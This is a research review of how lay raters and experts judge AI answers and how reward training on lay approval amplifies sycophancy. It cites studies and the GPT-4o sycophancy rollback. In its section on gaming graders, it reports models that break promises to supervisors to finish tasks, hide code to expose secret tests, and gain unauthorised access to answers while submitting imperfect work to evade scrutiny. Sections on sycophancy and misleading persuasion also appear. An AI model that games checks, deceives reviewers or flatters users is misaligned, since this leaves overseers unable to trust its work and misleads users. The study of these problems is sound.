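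In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied where lay raters and experts differ when they judge AI replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The raters looked for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorsing the user's own view of what had happened and who was to blame.

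Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults judged a sample of the replies. The table shows their agreement, measured by kappa in every row except the last, which uses the intraclass correlation, a similar measure.

| Ratings compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinically trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
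| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

When both trained raters marked a form of endorsement, most lay raters noticed it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). With so few cases, the true figure could be from 42% to 75%. When both trained raters saw none, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. At those rates, if a fifth of replies contained a given form of endorsement, about one in ten of the replies that the lay majority cleared would still contain it.

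Endorsement was also hard for the trained raters, whose agreement on it was only 0.40. The lay average matched the expert average about as closely, though averaging evens out individual quirks and so makes agreement look higher. But the lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases, which were presumably among the clearer ones because both trained raters had agreed on them.

Lay raters also found replies written as a friend and those written as a therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though the friend replies endorsed the user's view more often and reframed it less. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would therefore not notice this change in behaviour. But the ratings don't show that lay raters liked harmful replies. A user whose landlord really did cheat them may deserve agreement, and Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to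 users afterwards.

### Medical and legal advice

A wrong medical answer can read just as well as a right one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

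However, the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. Three models can be equally easy to understand without being equally accurate. The lay ratings of trust are more worrying, because people trusted the models about equally although the physicians found some more accurate than others. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The lay group was small and averaged about 25 years old, so older patients might respond differently.

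Other studies differ on how well lay people spot bad medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants found inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. In *But it sounded confident*, participants generally trusted accurate chatbot advice and often recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else, and a confident tone made little difference. The mistakes in the second study may have been easier to spot. In either case, a developer could not rely on lay raters to catch most of the dangerous errors.

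Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of lay people and professionals. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. Lay people and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. On the dietary questions, GPT-4 agreed with the lay people 80% of the time and with the dietitians 64%. On the mental health questions, it agreed with the lay people 80% of the time and with the psychologists 60%.

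The gap suggests that lay people and professionals prefer different answers, but it doesn't show how often. If GPT-4 matched one group on 80% of the dietary questions and the other on 64%, the two groups could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 44% to 84% of them. A developer who wants to know how well lay raters match experts has to compare the two groups directly.

Research on legal advice has mostly measured lay reactions. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 lay participants, using advice from lawyers and from a language model. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance. The experiments did not measure the quality of the advice, so it is unclear whether the preference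 for the model's advice was a mistake.

### How far do experts agree with one another?

Experts' disagreements limit how well anyone can match them. Suppose two clinicians give the same yes-or-no verdict on 75% of answers, and a developer compares a lay rater with one of the two at random. The lay rater can match both clinicians on that 75%, but only one of them on the other 25%. The highest average score is therefore 75% + 12.5% = 87.5%, so a lay rater who scores 70% is 17.5 percentage points below the maximum.

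Clinicians who judge chatbot answers agree with one another about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a review of more than 1,800 answers to people in serious mental health situations. Psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians agreed with one another on 75% of choices, and psychologists on 72%.

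HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, was designed to reduce disagreement. It replaces one overall verdict with specific criteria that 262 physicians wrote, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Such criteria make it easier to see what experts disagree about, but physicians still disagreed about whether particular answers met particular criteria. An AI grader matched the physicians about as well as they matched one another.

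Agreement is lower for research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions, mostly in computer science. Two experts ranked each set. They agreed on only 55.0% of the pairs of reports when a tie given by just one expert counted as a disagreement, but on 82.9% when ties were treated more leniently. The experts therefore ranked pairs in opposite orders much less often than the 55.0% figure suggests.

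The five experts also wanted different things from a report. One cared most about relevance and completeness, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. More training would not necessarily make them agree, because both priorities are reasonable.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether closer knowledge of a subject changes experts' judgments. In one round, the experts chose questions within or near their own field, and in another they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. An AI judge agreed with their overall preferences in 65.0% of comparisons in the first round and 57.3% in the second. The rounds had only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

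In a follow-up, the experts reviewed cases where they and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They insisted on their own answer about equally often in both rounds, but they switched to the AI's answer more often on the first-round questions and tended to call the difference a matter of opinion on their own topics. An expert working slightly outside their subject may therefore behave a little like a lay judge who defers to a professional. A developer who hires a doctor to check answers about rare cancers should ask about the doctor's specialty.

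The table lists these results alongside one from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports.

| What the experts judged | Source | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mental health answer was desirable | OpenAI | 71–77% |
| Better of two dietary answers | Szymanski and colleagues | 75% |
| Better of two mental health answers | Szymanski and colleagues | 72% |
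| Better of two research reports, ties allowed | Hwang and colleagues | 55% |
| Better of two AI-written research reports | *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because allowing ties makes exact agreement harder. They also depend on which answers the experts compare. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, agreement rose when they looked only at three systems that clearly differed in quality. Similarly, judges and juries disagree more often when the evidence is neither strong nor weak.

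Experts agree more when they can find the answer directly in the text. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about published papers on microbes and cancer, and at least two gave matching answers in 83.2% of 488 cases. This measure is lenient, because two of three people always match on a yes-or-no question. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in supportive conversations, where experts agreed well on whether a reply asked about the speaker's experiences, and much less on whether it showed understanding.

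### Where crowds do well

The strongest evidence for crowds comes from news. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans read only headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

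The crowd probably did well in part because many people know something about the news, and because its political balance let opposite biases partly cancel out. Neither advantage applies to a question about drug doses, where most lay raters know little and may all make the same plausible mistake. The fact-checkers also disagreed with one another fairly often, so the crowd did not have to meet a very demanding standard.

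Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on a much larger crowd. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past rate it as helpful. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system.

Community Notes still rely heavily on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes cite fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. These citations were especially common in notes on posts that belonged to a wider misinformation story. A platform that dismissed its fact-checkers because the crowd was doing well might therefore make the crowd's notes worse. This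 suggests that AI developers should give lay raters reliable references instead of asking them to judge from memory.

Crowds can also compare AI answers on qualities that a careful reader can see. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied answers based on retrieved documents, like those of an AI search engine. GPT-4o wrote half of the answers and people wrote the rest. About 420 crowdworkers made 47,320 judgments about which of two answers was better on a given quality, such as how easy it was to follow or how much of the topic it covered.

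At first the crowdworkers barely agreed, averaging 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. The average rose to 0.41 after Gienapp and colleagues removed roughly the least reliable quarter of the crowdworkers, and to 0.48 after they also removed pairs that were nearly impossible to tell apart. Some of the first increase was automatic, because their method identifies unreliable workers partly by how often they disagree with others. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of the difficult pairs and agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, so experts would not have solved that problem.

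Gienapp and colleagues consider the corrected labels reliable, and each judgment cost only about six cents. But they left out factual correctness because checking it would have required close comparison with the sources. Their result therefore supports using crowds to judge an answer's coverage and presentation, but not its factual correctness.

A single lay rater predicts poorly even what other lay people think. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well 900 AI assistant answers supported users' control over their own decisions. Each crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the crowd's average. Several lay ratings per answer are therefore much more useful than one. In some cases, a model also seems to predict average lay opinion better than a member of the public does.

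### What does a lay preference measure?

It is a bigger problem when a lay rater gives different answers to the same question than when raters with settled opinions disagree with each other, since people are entitled to different tastes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested for this inconsistency with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of AI answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. The students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and at a different time chose the better answer in each pair.

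Students' choices matched their own ratings in only 60% of cases, about as often as two different students made the same choice (59%). If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, the students were consistent in 88% of cases and clearly reversed their opinion in about 12%.

The format also affected which answers were hard to judge. Only about a quarter of the most disputed cases were disputed in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that choosing between two answers gives more reliable data than rating them separately, although developers often assume it does. Gienapp and colleagues did find pairwise choices more reliable, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.21 for separate ratings. This may be because Gienapp and colleagues asked about specific qualities, while the students had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant.

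Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many records of preference data do not contain preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and others form an opinion on the spot that would have been different if the questions had been worded or ordered differently. Raters may also understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical.

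Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in the PRISM dataset described earlier and in PluriHarms, whose raters scored how harmful various requests were. In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

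Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM in which a rating had moved by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them (57%) to raters who had no real opinion. Because they selected only these large changes, the 57% does not apply to preference data as a whole. The PluriHarms figure is more representative. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. But these cases came from only three pairs of requests, and people may reasonably disagree about whether two requests are equivalent.

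Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent raters rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction, so collecting more ratings would not cancel it out.

Consistent ratings can still be wrong, however. Someone who gave every request 100 would be consistent and would also raise the average, so part of the 13-point gap may come from people who often give high scores. The study doesn't show that the remaining raters were right about the 18.6%, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better model. They also accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

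Careless work explains some of the noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online participants classified texts from published research and agreed less with the original human coders than AI models did. Their agreement stayed low even on tasks that other coders found easy. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and depends on the wording and subject of the question. Developers can therefore remove some of the noise by hiring more careful raters, but they have to improve the questions to remove the rest.

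Repeating a few questions would be an easy way to find unstable answers. But it would not reveal that two raters mean different things by "helpful" if each applies their own meaning consistently, as the psychiatrists described earlier did with their own standards. To find that difference, the developer has to ask raters to explain some of their answers.

### Which judgments can lay raters make?

Lay raters are the right people to ask how users will react to an answer, including whether they will find it clear, pleasant or comforting. Experts would only be substitutes for users on these questions. Lay ratings can also stand in for expert ones when two answers differ clearly in coverage or presentation, or when balanced groups judge everyday claims in the news. In each case the developer needs several raters per item and should expect little from comparisons between answers of similar quality.

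Lay raters cannot stand in for experts on whether medical advice is accurate, complete and safe, because an answer can read well and still show no sign of what is wrong or missing. The same applies to judging whether a supportive reply strengthens a user's mistaken view of events. High lay ratings on these questions are weak evidence that an answer is safe. Expert ratings also need careful interpretation, because two clinicians may disagree in a quarter of cases.

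The evidence is thin for legal advice, where the main experiments measured willingness to act, and for research reports, where the studies used only experts. Chi and colleagues made the most direct comparison on AI answers, but used only 60 replies and two trained raters. Most of the studies gave lay people little training and nothing to consult, so they may underestimate what better-informed raters could do. German lay judges who had read the case file were more successful when they dissented, and lay raters with a good reference to consult might also do better.

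## What happens when an AI system is trained on lay approval?

Raters who prefer a smooth but wrong answer can do more damage than a jury that believes a smooth but dishonest witness. The jury gets one case wrong, but a reward model trained on the raters' choices makes the chatbot more likely to give such answers in conversations that no rater will ever see.

Most comparisons of lay raters and experts use a fixed set of answers. Training changes the answers in response to the ratings, so a weakness in the raters' judgment that affects few ratings at first can matter much more later.

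### How a slight bias grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests. Suppose a chatbot at first agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters compare the two answers and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds warmer. A reward model that reproduces their choices scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points.

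Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a lead. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(strength × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength is how hard the developer pushes for high scores rather than keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour. With only two possible answers, this gives

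odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (0.55 / 0.45)^strength.

The table shows how often the chatbot would agree with the mistake, depending on how often raters choose the agreeable answer.

| Strength of training | Raters choose it 45% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 23% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% | 65% |
| 10 | 3% | 65% | 94% |
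| 20 | under 1% | 93% | over 99% |

Raters who choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time can therefore produce a chatbot that agrees 93% of the time. Adding raters would make this worse if the developer used the majority's choice. A majority of five such raters, choosing independently, would pick the agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the rate in the last column. But if raters lean slightly towards the correction, as in the 45% column, the same training almost eliminates agreeable answers.

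Strong reactions count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 10% in a tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The average lead then slightly favours the correction, so weak training would reduce agreement overall. Training also has little to amplify if the chatbot hardly ever agrees with the mistake to begin with. If it agrees 0.1% of the time, training with a strength of 10 and the 55% lean would raise that only to about 0.7%.

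Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%. When a program picked the highest-scoring of many answers, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and less common on the rest.

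Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. Courts do not let a party to a case sit on the jury, but a user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is rating a response to their own question.

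### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account OpenAI published on 29 April, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

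The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated test results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. OpenAI also had expert testers, who are experienced model designers, try out the new version by hand, as they do with each new version. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it, although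 OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to act on the good metrics or the testers' subjective impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

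Lay and expert signals conflicted, and OpenAI sided with the lay ones. But the A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because users' clicks had helped shape the model and were also among the measures OpenAI used to approve it.

The episode is weaker evidence for expert judgment than it may appear, because the testers' unease was vague and OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, so it is understandable that the company gave one vague worry little weight.

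Users also helped expose the problem within days. A click right after an answer and a complaint after a weekend of use are both lay judgments, but the complaint reflects more experience with the model. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

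These changes bring the process closer to Japan's concurrence rule, since good user ratings are no longer supposed to be enough if experts object. But OpenAI still decides which objections are serious enough to stop a release.

### Does approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wrong answers that look right are harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval produces more of these wrong answers.

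The researchers trained small models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. For the reading task, the reward came from a model based either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward was for passing two simple tests, because the people who would judge the programs tended to run only two or three.

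Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers who had three minutes per answer. The ten for the programming task were students who knew the programming language well and had ten minutes per answer. Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
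|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

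Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious weakness in the reading results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could not tell whether an answer was right. As a result, training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

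Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model and the full stories, which had been cut short in the original. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. That pattern also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, although accuracy stayed near chance. The original finding is therefore fragile. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found smaller problems in the programming task, but doubt that these explain most of the effect there.

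In their reply, which appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues explain that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes much lay rating, but it does not justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. They defend that choice by saying that cutting text from the input is common in popular training software.

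Both results make sense if the effect of training depends on what the rater can check. A model can gain by being right when the reward reflects the evidence, but it only has to sound right when the reward depends solely on how an answer sounds. A lay rater who judges an answer about drug doses from memory is closer to the second case. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

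### How persuasive can an AI system be?

Sounding right could become a bigger problem as models get more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in almost 19,000 online conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it.

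Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 payment to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

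The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods, and how much they thought the other side had made up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

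Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection when lay people rate chatbot answers, because they usually do so straight after reading, when the effect is likely to be strongest. But Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, and measured political opinions and donations rather than ratings of answers. Their results show a weakness that training on approval could exploit, but not how often it does.

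### Experts and automated graders can be gamed too

Developers also train models on automatic checks, such as tests of whether a program works. A model may learn to pass these checks instead of doing what the developer wants. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the checks reward what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, from different stages of one training run, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

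Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they said the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed wishes therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, but only 16 points early on.

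The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents. The main change was that it kept its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, which suggests that good behaviour in a test may depend on who seems to be marking it. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Over training, the models sided more with the grader, while the balance between siding with users and siding with OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little.

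These experiments used an automated grader, so they are not direct evidence about lay approval. They also cover only one training run and mostly short tasks. Still, a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could do the same with an expert.

Højmark and colleagues also describe cases from other tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model designed its solution to get past a more careful reviewer, who might have questioned a perfect score.

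Replacing lay raters with an AI judge can also introduce bias. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI judges can be swayed by an answer's length or position, and can favour their own writing. The paper's own study of 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu found that votes tended to go to emotional and memorable answers, whereas AI models trying to write popular answers added more explicit reasoning. Training on an AI judge's preferences might therefore produce different faults from training on users' votes, without making answers more accurate.

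Hans pointed out that lawyers also adapt to juries. But an opposing lawyer can attack a misleading argument, and each lawyer learns from a limited number of verdicts from different juries. Training can test an enormous number of answers against the same reward model, and nobody argues the other side unless the developer arranges it.

### Are experts harder to please with a wrong answer?

Experts are probably harder to mislead than lay people on some questions within their field, such as whether a reply endorses a user's one-sided account, which lay majorities often missed. Knowledge also seems to help a little against persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the better-informed listeners were still members of the public, and the lead among them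 remained substantial.

Experts could improve training even if they made some mistakes. In the earlier example, replacing raters who choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time with experts who choose it 45% of the time would make training discourage that answer instead of encouraging it. But if a mistake fools most experts too, training on their approval would make it more common, and their agreement would falsely reassure people that the answer was right.

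None of these experiments trained matching models on lay and expert approval to see which group was easier to mislead. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, yet they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. That counts against assuming that competence is enough to keep evaluators from being misled, but the study did not compare evaluators of different ability, and problems with its design make the size of the effect uncertain.

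The GPT-4o testers' experience does not settle the question either, because they judged a model whose new reward signal came from other people's clicks. If OpenAI had trained the model on the testers' own ratings, its answers might have adapted to their tastes too, and they might have noticed nothing wrong.

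## How could lay preference data and expert review be combined?

A developer that collects both lay and expert judgments has to decide what to ask each group, what each may see, and whose answer counts when they differ. Courts have tried many solutions, but often under conditions that AI companies don't share.

### Which court findings carry over?

| Court finding | What it depends on | Does AI oversight share this condition? |
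|---|---|---|
| American judges and juries agree in about three-quarters of trials | Plea bargains remove many of the clearest cases | No. Developers choose which answers to compare |
| Judges convict on middling evidence more often than juries | The law sets one standard of proof for both | Rarely. Two raters may mean different things by "safe" |
| German lay judges seldom prevail against the professional | The professional leads the discussion and knows the file | Only if raters see an expert's opinion before they answer |
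| Replacing one Swedish lay judge can change verdicts | Three lay judges cast binding votes | Partly. Raters' attitudes matter too, but developers can use more raters |
| Lay judges have more influence where the court needs their votes | The law fixes the voting rule | No. The developer sets the rule and can change it |

A developer has an easier task than a court researcher because the developer can sample answers at random and measure how often lay raters and experts agree on ordinary ones.

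The task is harder at scale because no company could have three people discuss each of millions of conversations. Most lay judgments of AI answers will still be made quickly, by people working alone.

A German lay judge who outvotes the professional still serves the rest of a five-year term, whereas a company can stop giving work to a paid rater who keeps contradicting its reference answers. The remaining raters will then agree with the company more often without being any more accurate.

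The biggest difference is that training can adapt a model's answers to its raters' weaknesses, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. A developer therefore can't measure its raters' error rate once and assume it will hold for the next version of the model.

### Asking separate questions

Suppose a user has missed a dose of blood-pressure medicine, and a chatbot advises taking two tablets the next day. The developer could split the question of whether this answer is acceptable into three parts. Experts could answer the factual question of how likely the advice is to injure someone. A representative group of lay people could decide how much risk is tolerable before the chatbot should send the user to a pharmacist, and users could judge whether the answer is clear and kind. Separating these questions would help the developer avoid mistaking a difference in standards, like the one between the psychiatrists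 or between judges and juries, for an error.

Answering three questions takes more effort than clicking once. People also find probabilities hard, as jurors seemed to when they tried to put standards of proof into numbers. Lay raters would probably do better if they were given a concrete description, such as "one in 1,000 people who follow this advice will faint", and asked to choose what the chatbot should do.

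Lay people have blind spots on values as well. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play people of different races, genders and politics and make everyday choices. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which the groups had chosen differently and asked which case more urgently needed a review for bias. Participants who saw the same pair picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance.

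Participants' combined choices were still informative. Seventy of the 306 cases were clearly higher or lower priority, when random choices would have produced about 17. But participants tended to pass over stereotypes they found believable. A case in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th. Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording dissenting views, because a ranking can hide both those groups' views and dissent.

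### Deciding who sees what, and when

Lay raters should answer before they see an expert's view, so that they don't defer to it. Experts should not see the lay votes at first either, since each group can influence the other, as may happen in Korea. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which disagreements among AI models determine which passages the experts label, but the experts see none of the models' predictions and must give a written reason for each label. Answering independently takes longer than confirming somebody else's answer.

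Lay raters and experts also need the same information, since lay judges who can't see the case file find it harder to defend their views. Both groups could first answer from the conversation alone, then read the same reference material and answer again. The second round takes time, and a misleading reference would bias everyone in the same direction.

The user's earlier messages are part of this information. Advice that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone who mentioned a pregnancy ten messages earlier. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) therefore scores each answer both on its own and against what the model could have known about the user.

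### Choosing a voting rule for each harm

A unanimity rule must specify which decision requires unanimous agreement. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), three physicians rated how much harm various clinical actions would do, and an action counted as severe only if all three said so. Otherwise it dropped one level. This guards against exaggerating the danger of AI advice, but if the same rule decided which answers to block, one physician who doubted that the harm was severe could overrule the other two.

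*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) required unanimity for approval instead. Four AI judges assessed 50 answers to medical questions. They passed 16 answers that the stricter of two clinicians would have failed when two approvals were enough, but only eight or nine such answers when all four had to approve. With so few answers, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

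For advice that could kill someone, a single objection from a lay rater or an expert should therefore hold an answer back until another expert has reviewed it. For rudeness or dull writing, a lay majority is enough, because the stricter rule would cause too many false alarms.

### Recording dissent and checking agreement

When experts overrule a lay majority, they should have to say which fact or standard the lay raters got wrong. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal for scientific peer review. It argues that the reviewer who criticises a paper should not alone decide how much the criticism counts. Someone else should first check whether the evidence supports the criticism, and the record should show when a poorly supported judgment influenced a decision.

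The procedure was tested on one borderline paper, with ChatGPT, four human supervisors and an experienced area chair (who recommends which papers to accept). All four supervisors found checking an AI-written critique easier than ordinary reviewing, but the chair's task did not become clearly easier or harder. A trial on one paper can show only that the procedure is workable.

Experts who are required to give reasons might write empty ones, much as German judges who lose a vote can sabotage the result through the written judgment. The developer should therefore also keep every original vote, so that an auditor can work out what the outcome would have been under a different rule without relying on the summary.

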